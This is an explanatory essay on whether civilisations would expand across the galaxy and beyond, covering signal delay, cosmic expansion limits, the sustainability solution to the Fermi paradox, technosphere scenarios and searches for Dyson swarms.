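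*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*, a forum post, argues that this lack of control is dangerous. Settlement could create hundreds of thousands of independent societies, and one of them might release something that no other could stop, such as hostile self-copying machines. If 100,000 societies each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so every year, it would happen about once every 10,000 years. The post concludes that before the first ship leaves, people need a system of government that can prevent this, with enforcers at each star who can act without waiting for orders. One commenter replies that a superintelligent AI would probably exist by then and could govern each new settlement. That would remove the delay in enforcement only if the local enforcers kept to their original instructions for thousands of years.

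### What works without a reply

Signal delay makes news older but does not reduce the amount that arrives. A colony 108 light years away could receive everything the Sun's residents published, in a continuous stream, 108 years late. But if the population doubled every 25 years and output grew with it, about 95% of everything ever published would always be less than 108 years old, and so would not yet have reached the colony.

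Nielsen (2017), in *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, considers a civilisation that sends a message and collapses before the answer comes. He argues that only one-way messages make sense over such long delays. He also describes a "temporally distributed" civilisation of travellers who fly close to light speed. Time passes more slowly on board, so groups with similar journeys could arrange to meet and still belong to the same period of history, although more time would have passed on the worlds they visited. At 0.87c, a trip of 108 light years takes 124 years by the clocks at home and about 60 on the ship.

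Colonies could also follow rules that their founders agreed before leaving, such as never settling a star that already has people. *Far Coordination*, another forum post, suggests that societies could cooperate even where no signal can pass between them, because two societies that face the same problem and reason in the same way would reach the same decision. That seems plausible for technical standards, but it is much less reliable for dividing resources, where each side gains by cheating and neither knows whether the other still reasons as it used to.

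### Whether a type III population would be one civilisation

If separate societies around every star in the Milky Way used all the starlight, their combined power would count as type III even if none of them had heard of most of the others.

A single government over all the settlements is hard to imagine. If the frontier expands at 0.1c, a message from the centre of a settled region 1,000 light years in radius would take over 1,100 years to reach the frontier, and the reply would take as long again. The settled area would grow by half during the exchange. For a larger region, the proportional growth would be the same but the wait would be longer, and it is unclear whether any institution or set of values could last that long.

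Ord (2021) argues in *The Edges of Our Universe* that this independence makes many separate settlements much harder to destroy than one, but that their values may drift so far that new civilisations have in effect replaced the original. "Type III civilisation" looks like a misleading name for what would probably be billions of civilisations with a common ancestry.

### The case for staying compact

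Kardashev (1985), in *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations*, assumed that civilisations always face problems that demand activity on a larger scale. He supported this with an argument resembling mathematical induction, that whatever mass, power and information a civilisation uses, it can work out how to organise twice as much. Even if another doubling is always possible, it need not take the same time as the last one.

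Kardashev nevertheless expected these "supercivilizations" to be compact enough to exchange information quickly. His "Urbanization Hypothesis" was that civilisations would make contact, unite and gather in a few small regions, because this would best promote science and culture. He gave his own subjective probabilities:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Civilisations across 1–10 billion light years unite in one compact object | 60% |
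| They unite within large clusters of galaxies | 20% |
| They unite within large galaxies | 10% |
| They destroy themselves before contact | 10% |
| They colonise all of space | 0% |
| Humanity is the first and still alone | 0% |

The two zeros are hard to defend. Kardashev ruled out complete colonisation because settlers should already have reached Earth, but their absence proves little if no other intelligent life has evolved yet. He rejected that possibility because microbes appeared on Earth soon after heavy meteorite bombardment ended, which is weak evidence about how often intelligence evolves.

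Waste heat also limits how compact a powerful civilisation can be. Kardashev's example is a spinning solid disc with the power and mass of 10^12 Suns. To radiate its heat at 300 K, it needs a radius of 12 parsecs, or 39 light years, so a message from the centre to the rim and back would take 78 years. For the Milky Way's 10^37 watts, the same formula gives

R = √(P / 2πσT^4) = √(10^37 / (2π × 459)) = 5.9 × 10^16 metres

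or 6.2 light years, where P is the power, T the temperature and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. A reply from the opposite edge would take 25 years, compared with about 200,000 across the galaxy itself. That is a huge improvement, if anyone could bring the material together. Most of it would be hydrogen and helium, which nobody can build with until they have fused it into heavier elements.

Ćirković makes the broader argument that, beyond some size, further expansion makes a civilisation less efficient because of signal delay, limited bandwidth and noise. He compares two deliberately simple models. The "empire-state" keeps adding territory among the stars, which leads towards type III. The "city-state" stays in its home system, perhaps fetching resources from a few neighbouring systems, and concentrates on using its resources better. It could still send out probes to watch the galaxy, as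 Greek cities kept scouts and agents abroad.

Most of Ćirković's case rests on other arguments. He expects advanced minds to lose the biological drive to reproduce, and he thinks interstellar expansion will always take a lot of resources. A force built to conquer other worlds could also turn on its own citizens. A civilisation would not have to leave a dying star, since the gravity of the star's collapsed remnant could supply at least ten times as much energy as fusion did. He also points out that city-states have been far more common in history than empires, but admits that this is his weakest argument.

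The argument about motives seems too confident. Digital minds that like making copies of themselves would still come to outnumber those that don't, whatever happened to biology. The argument from delay is sounder, but it applies only to work that people have to do together. Delay is a reason to keep one enormous computer compact, but a group that wants more people to live good lives loses little if those people are too far apart to talk.

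### Why some groups would leave anyway

*Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2018) argues that a type III civilisation would probably expand to other galaxies. If it had self-copying spacecraft, even a mild preference for expansion in any one of its 10^11 solar systems would be enough. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) adds that the whole effort need not require building more than one such craft.

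Jason Wright's objection to the "monocultural fallacy" works the same way, and it gets stronger as the number of settlements grows. If each of 1,000 independent settlements had a 1% chance of choosing to expand, the chance that none did would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The calculation fails if the settlements share a culture or a reliable enforcer.

Because of signal delay, a city-state can therefore enforce its decision to stay compact only while everyone still lives around one star. A type II society could detect a forbidden starship within hours and perhaps stop it. After a few successful departures, nobody at home could prevent the colonies from sending out ships of their own.

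### Galaxies beyond reach and beyond signalling

Settlers who leave the Milky Way face a further limit because dark energy is speeding up the expansion of space. Gravity holds together the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies, but galaxies outside it are moving away ever faster.

Let a(t) be the size of the universe at time t relative to its size now. The farthest distance a light signal can ever cover, measured on today's map of the galaxies, is

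D = ∫ c dt / a(t)

from now to the infinite future. If distances grow exponentially at a rate H, then a(t) = e^(Ht) and the integral is c/H. In the standard model of cosmology, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. H is then 0.693/12, or 0.058 per billion years, which puts the limit at 17.3 billion light years. Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion, because the present rate is somewhat higher, at 0.069 per billion years. This limit exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating, as *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) notes.

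Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies, containing 10^21 to 10^23 stars, are within reach. They make up less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, and about three become unreachable every year. Hurrying would gain very little, however, because waiting a million years loses only 0.02% of them. After about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group will be reachable.

Signalling home is harder than getting there. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats D as a budget that both travel and messages use up. A front moving at an average fraction v of light speed spends R/v of it to reach distance R, and each message between there and home spends another R. The farthest colony that can still exchange n successive messages with home is therefore at

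R = vD / (1 + vn)

The front eventually reaches a distance of vD. The share of the final volume that can exchange n messages with home is 1/(1 + vn)^3. For a single message home, this share is one half when v = 2^(1/3) − 1, or about 0.26, so if the front moves faster than 0.26c, no message from most of the final volume can ever reach home.

| Front speed | Final radius (billion light years) | Share that can signal home | Share that can also get a reply |
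|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.7 | 75% | 58% |
| 0.26c | 4.3 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5c | 8.3 | 30% | 12.5% |
| Close to c | 16.6 | 12.5% | 4% |

Faster expansion leaves a larger share of colonies out of contact, but it also increases the number in contact. At nearly light speed, about 166 times as many galaxies could signal home as at 0.1c. Closer galaxies could exchange more messages with home. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 successive messages with NGC 300, a large galaxy 6 million light years away, but only about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away.

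Whether anyone would settle the silent region, from which colonies could never send anything back, depends on who decides. Olson points out that a single mind interested only in its home galaxy would gain nothing from such colonies, so it should stop expanding. But if the residents of each new galaxy want the next one for themselves, expansion continues even after everyone has forgotten the original purpose. Olson compares the most distant colonies to descendants whom people care about but will never meet.

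Computing gives a stronger reason to stay compact at this scale. The universe cools as it expands, and colder computers need less energy. Ord calculates that distant galaxies would have to send their results home within about 150 billion years. A society that waited until the universe was 500 billion years old could do roughly a billion times as much computing with the same energy. One galaxy used this way might therefore match a billion galaxies that had to send their results early. This is an upper bound, since nobody knows whether computers could work at such low temperatures.

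### How much growth the reachable universe allows

Ord puts the power of all the stars within reach at about 4 × 10^46 watts. Power use could therefore double log2(4 × 10^9), or 32, more times from the Milky Way's 10^37 watts, or 111 times from humanity's present 20 terawatts. Expanding at 0.1c would reach only a thousandth of the volume reachable at light speed, which removes ten doublings from each total.

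If a population doubled every 25 years, 32 doublings would take 800 years, but reaching half of the galaxies would take 30 billion years even at light speed. A population growing by only one part in a million a year would still complete the 32 doublings in 22 million years. By then, light from the Milky Way would have covered barely a thousandth of the distance to the limit.

The limit is less certain than these figures suggest. *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports that recent galaxy surveys, combined with measurements of the universe's oldest light, depart from the standard model at 3.1 sigma, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 500 tries. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find compelling evidence that dark energy is weakening. In one model they tested, the data favour a future in which the universe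 may eventually collapse.

If the acceleration of the universe's expansion weakened slightly, the number of galaxies within reach would still be finite. If it stopped and the universe did not collapse, settlers could keep reaching new galaxies for ever. Ord doubts that this would give any one civilisation unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before settlers arrive, and in a large enough universe they would eventually meet other civilisations on every side, however rarely those arise.

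## Whether expansion stops once growth slows

Even if settlers always have another star to reach, they cannot multiply at a fixed rate for ever. This slowdown does not by itself mean that their expansion must end. Suppose settlement spreads through the Milky Way's disc at a tenth of the speed of light. When the settled region is 1,000 light years in radius, settlers reach about 2,500 new stars a year, which adds 0.02% to the number already settled. At 10,000 light years, they reach 25,000 a year, but this adds only 0.002%.

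A population whose exponential growth has ended might therefore keep spreading at a falling relative rate. It might also collapse or hold steady, and small islands are the usual examples of both. Dutil and Dumas describe economists' models of Easter Island, in which people exhaust their resources and their numbers crash, although archaeologists now dispute that this happened. On Tikopia, another Pacific island, people damaged their forests and fisheries at first, then held their population near 1,300 for centuries through infanticide, abortion and a rule that only first-born sons could have children. The models treat each island as closed, so they cannot show what happens when people have somewhere else to go.

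### McInnes's argument

Besides calculating where the light cage lies, Colin McInnes made a claim about what happens there, which Wright and colleagues summarise. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A civilisation's use of resources grows by a fixed percentage every year.
2. It obtains the extra resources by enlarging the sphere it has settled.
3. The edge of the sphere would eventually have to outrun light, so growth at that rate must end.
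4. The settlements share one economy, so they all run short together.
5. The civilisation then either collapses and dies out, or deliberately limits its growth to a level it can sustain permanently.
6. Either way, it stops founding settlements.

The first three steps are sound for any society that grows this way, although better efficiency could give it a limited amount of extra time. The fourth is doubtful because signals take time to travel. With a 25-year doubling time and a front moving at light speed, news of a shortage at the edge would take 108 years to reach the centre.

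The fifth step ignores the possibility of a gradual slowdown. Beyond the light cage, the growth rate halves each time the settled radius doubles. The first doubling takes 3/γ years, where γ is the original growth rate, whatever the speed of the front. At 2% growth a year, that is 150 years. The world population growth rate fell by more than half in the 57 years after its 1963 peak, faster than the light cage would require. No collapse caused that slowdown or followed from it.

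The slowdown is more abrupt around individual stars. A population that doubles every 25 years goes from using half of its star's light to using all of it in 25 years, and it cannot export the surplus people. Collapse seems more likely there than at the light cage. But a colony doubling at that rate would already have had about 1,200 years to launch ships, between growing large enough to build them and filling its star.

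### The sustainability solution

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen aliens if intelligent life is common and could have spread across the galaxy long ago. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, answer that the fast growth behind this expectation may be impossible to sustain. Their argument has five premises:

1. A civilisation that kept growing quickly could spread through the galaxy in 1–100 million years, far less than the 10 billion years for which the galaxy's disc has existed.
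2. Exponential growth eventually exhausts any finite supply of resources.
3. Other civilisations probably face the same constraint as humans.
4. Fast growers therefore slow down or collapse, either before they fill the galaxy or soon afterwards.
5. Slow growers spread too slowly to have reached Earth yet.

If all five hold, the absence of visible aliens rules out only civilisations that both grow fast and last. Slow-growing civilisations and the survivors of collapsed ones could still be common.

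Haqq-Misra and Baum support the second and third premises with human examples. Some societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not grown exponentially, and the growth of humanity as a whole is slowing. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes up their objection that the paradox depends on reading human history as one colonial expansion after another. The objection is fair as a description of most societies, but people still settled nearly all the habitable land on Earth because only some groups needed to expand.

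Haqq-Misra and Baum write that a slower-growing humanity could still colonise space, and that a civilisation could in principle fill the galaxy quickly and then settle into a sustainable state. They set the second case aside only because nobody has observed it. Dutil and Dumas come closer to saying that slow growth ends expansion. They argue that most civilisations last a few hundred years, and that the survivors will have zero growth, which would greatly reduce the pressure to colonise.

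Mullan and Haqq-Misra call the sustainability solution "a compelling possibility", partly because reaching type I may overheat a planet. But they also point out that a population with no growth could divide itself among the galaxy's stars over any timescale.

The fifth premise is the weak point. A front that set out 10 billion years ago and has not yet crossed 100,000 light years must have averaged less than 3 kilometres a second. Stars drift past one another at about ten times that speed and carry any settlers with them. Newman and Sagan's front, at 1 kilometre a second, would be slow enough, but their result depends on very low rates of growth and emigration and on stars that do not move relative to one another. Slow growth explains the absence of visitors only if the settlers also started late, died out or almost never launched a ship.

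### The objections of Wright and colleagues

Wright and colleagues argue that anyone who explains the absence of aliens by unsustainable growth must provide three things: a mechanism that makes fast-growing civilisations collapse, a reason it also stops them from settling other stars, and a reason it applies to every species and every colony at all times. They find that neither McInnes nor the team of Haqq-Misra and Baum provides all three. Many civilisations on Earth have collapsed, for example, while the human population has kept growing.

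Their main objection is that population growth within a civilisation differs from the spread of many civilisations across a galaxy. They compare this spread to the first human migrations out of Africa. Each band could exhaust its surroundings or die out while the number of bands continued to rise, because there was always more land within walking distance. Shortages could limit the total only once people had occupied the best land everywhere.

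Comparing interstellar settlement to migration on foot makes it look easier than it would be. A band on foot could live off the land, but settlers at another star would have to build their own air supply. Even so, as in the model by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, collapse stops the spread only if settlements die out faster than they establish new ones, and the end of exponential growth doesn't make that likely.

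They also reject the idea that overcrowding has to drive settlement. Small groups of Europeans first settled the Americas and Australia for social and political reasons once they had the ships, not because Europe had filled up. A society with a stable population might settle more stars than a fast-growing one, since it would last longer and could keep launching ships.

Expansion can continue with very little effort. In a 2021 simulation, slow ships settled the inner galaxy. Each settlement launched ships at most once every 100,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams, not every 10,000 as Roughly Daily reported.

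The "monocultural fallacy" matters here too, because one expanding civilisation among many would be enough to undermine the sustainability solution. Hart had made this point with imaginary aliens from Vega, who might have had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC but could have changed their minds a thousand years later. Their neighbours at Sirius and Procyon would all have had to stay at home too. For an even chance that none of 1,000 independent civilisations ever expands, each must have less than a 0.07% chance of doing so. With only ten civilisations, the figure is 6.7%. The sustainability solution is therefore plausible if civilisations are few, but their rarity would then already explain much of their apparent absence.

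Wright and colleagues add that faster-than-light travel would make the sustainability solution more believable. A civilisation that could cross the galaxy quickly might have one government and one economy, so it could limit its growth everywhere or collapse everywhere. Without such travel, the distance between colonies protects them from each other's mistakes.

The two arguments still show that exponential growth must end and that some civilisations will collapse when it does, but not that every civilisation would collapse or stop launching ships. A society could have a separate reason never to leave its own star, such as a ban it could enforce, but it would need that reason whether or not its population was growing.

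### Ten versions of Earth's next thousand years

Most projections assume that a society needs more space as it uses more energy. In the 2024 study *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu try not to assume this from the start. They set out ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years of the technosphere, meaning all of humanity's technology and infrastructure.

The method starts by combining broad conditions. The future economy is either one of scarcity or one of plenty; one ruler, a few, everyone or no one holds power; and society is hierarchical or not. That gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. The researchers scored every pair of conditions from 0 to 3 for consistency and threw out any combination with a poor match, such as a single ruler over a society without hierarchy. Three combinations survived. They did the same with five features of technology, including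 where most of it is located and whether anyone plans its development, which reduced 360 combinations to 11. They then merged similar cases and combined the two sets to produce the ten scenarios. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions.

Growth is zero in three scenarios. Society has collapsed into a stable state in two, swings between growth and collapse in one, and is still growing in four. Only one scenario has growth fast enough that it could lead to interstellar expansion.

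A companion paper, also called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, lists each scenario's energy use and how far away its people can obtain resources. The growth rates below are simple averages over the 1,000 years, calculated from the first and last values, so they don't show any rises and falls in between.

| Scenario | Power use compared with today | Average growth a year | Outer limit of resources |
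|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 0.05 times | −0.30% | Earth |
| Restoration | 0.5 times | −0.07% | Earth |
| Golden Age | 1.3 times | 0.03% | Neptune |
| Ouroboros | 3 times | 0.12% | The Moon |
| Big Brother is Watching | 3 times | 0.12% | Neptune |
| Out of Eden | 3 times | 0.12% | Edge of the solar wind |
| Transhumanism | 5 times | 0.16% | Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune |
| Wild West | 13 times | 0.26% | Asteroid belt |
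| Sword of Damocles | 33 times | 0.35% | Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune |
| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 times | 0.97% | Edge of the solar wind |

People use the same amount of energy in the Ouroboros and Out of Eden scenarios, but in Out of Eden they can draw on resources about 50,000 times as far away. In Golden Age, energy use rises by only a third in 1,000 years while people gain access to everything out to Neptune. Even in Deus Ex Machina, the fastest-growing scenario, energy use grows by an average of almost exactly 1% a year, the rate Kardashev considered cautious. It ends at 3 × 10^17 watts, about a billionth of the Sun's output.

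Power use could also grow enormously without much new territory. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis consider hypothetical societies, which they call "stellivores", that barely expand but pull matter off a star and use its energy far faster than the star would release it as light. Nobody has shown that any known pair of stars is a stellivore.

The ten scenarios are weak evidence about which future is likely. The researchers assigned no probabilities, so growth in four of the ten does not mean a 40% chance of growth. They also left out extinction, and every scenario includes recognisable humans and a living Earth. All ten stay inside the solar system, so they cannot show whether a steady population would go on to settle other stars. In the researchers' judgement, they do show that a civilisation can expand into space with zero growth in energy use.

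### Searching for Dyson swarms

If growth in energy use usually continued until it met physical limits, old civilisations should be detectable by their waste heat. A society that used all of a Sun-like star's light and released the heat at 255 K (−18 °C) would need a radiating surface as large as a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit. The star would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the mid-infrared.

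The early searches used the IRAS infrared satellite. In a series of searches described by Wright and colleagues, Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura found no likely swarm, partial or complete, around 365 Sun-like stars within 82 light years or another 180 at similar distances. Richard Carrigan examined about 11,000 infrared sources across the sky. The best match to a Dyson sphere had a temperature of 376 K but was more likely a distant red giant.

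Newer surveys cover far more stars. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined data from the Gaia star-mapping satellite, the ground-based 2MASS survey and WISE, a NASA infrared telescope. It identified seven candidates among about 5 million stars. All seven are red dwarfs, and infrared light makes up roughly 7–17% of each one's total output. Dust from colliding planets can produce such an excess, but astronomers had seen that much dust only around red dwarfs with signs of youth, which the seven candidates lacked.

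A simpler explanation is that the heat came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, or 12 arcseconds at 22 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy's heat could appear to come from a star in front of it. Later in 2024, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. Only about 0.5% of red dwarfs emit steady radio waves that surveys can detect, so the sources were more likely to be galaxies.

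Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then used the James Webb Space Telescope to look at candidates D and E, which had no radio source nearby. The images, taken in 2025, show a galaxy billions of light years away about 1 arcsecond from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2% of the combined light for D and 10% for E. A Dyson sphere would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small to appear as a separate object.

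*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) checked nine candidates, including three that were not among the original seven, against older images and radio data. Together, the follow-up studies leave two without an obvious alternative:

| Candidates | Evidence for another source |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images and spectra show background galaxies |
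| B and C | Strong: a radio source at B and a faint companion 3.5 arcseconds from C |
| A and G | Suggestive: radio sources about 5 arcseconds away |
| H and J | Marginal |
| F and I | None obvious in archived data |

The archive check found nothing obvious at F or I, but this is little reason for optimism. It also found nothing obvious at D or E, and the sharper Webb images then showed a galaxy beside each.

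The search does not rule out swarms around the other 5 million stars. Young stars wrapped in dust look much like partial Dyson spheres, so astronomers have to discard many ambiguous cases, and a real swarm could be among them. Zackrisson and colleagues note that earlier limits from the project were fairly weak except for swarms that cover nearly the whole star.

### What missing heat says about growth

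Other galaxies provide a larger sample. Before WISE, James Annis looked for galaxies that were too dim for their mass or motion, as they would be if swarms hid at least 75% of their starlight. He found none among 57 spiral and 106 elliptical galaxies. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data for waste heat. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. If the search caught every galaxy that did, the true share of such galaxies is probably below 1 in 33,000.

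That is good evidence that civilisations which spread across a galaxy and use nearly all its light are rare. Astronomers are unlikely to have missed them just by observing galaxies too early. Wright and colleagues estimate that settling a galaxy takes around 1% of its age, so astronomers should seldom see one partly settled. At each star, a civilisation whose energy use grew 1% a year would also go from using 0.1% of the light to using all of it in only about 700 years.

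But a lack of waste heat only limits how much energy civilisations could be using, and is very little evidence of how many stars they occupy. A civilisation using half the starlight in its galaxy would have fallen below the 85% threshold. If people settled all 200 billion stars in the Milky Way and stopped growing at type I around each one, their combined power use would be 2 × 10^27 watts, one part in five billion of the galaxy's starlight. At 2,400 watts each, there would be 8 × 10^23 people, five times as many as a full Dyson swarm around the Sun could support, and no search of this kind would detect them.

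The failure to detect waste heat has several possible explanations. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that the sustainability solution predicts this result. The same result would be expected if no other civilisations existed, or if they released their heat at temperatures too low for WISE to detect. Wright and colleagues think that if searches for both heat and radio signals keep failing, the simplest explanation is that humanity is alone. But their argument about slow settlement makes the heat searches less decisive, because stable societies with modest energy needs could fill a galaxy without these searches detecting them.

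Inspecting planets more closely might not reveal such societies either. In three of the ten technosphere scenarios, Earth's atmosphere would look the same from a distance as it did before farming began, even though the societies in them have extensive technology. Haqq-Misra and Baum therefore favour searching the solar system for probes or abandoned equipment, which a slow-growing civilisation could have sent without using much power. Nobody has found any, but an object 1–10 metres across in the asteroid belt could easily have gone unnoticed.
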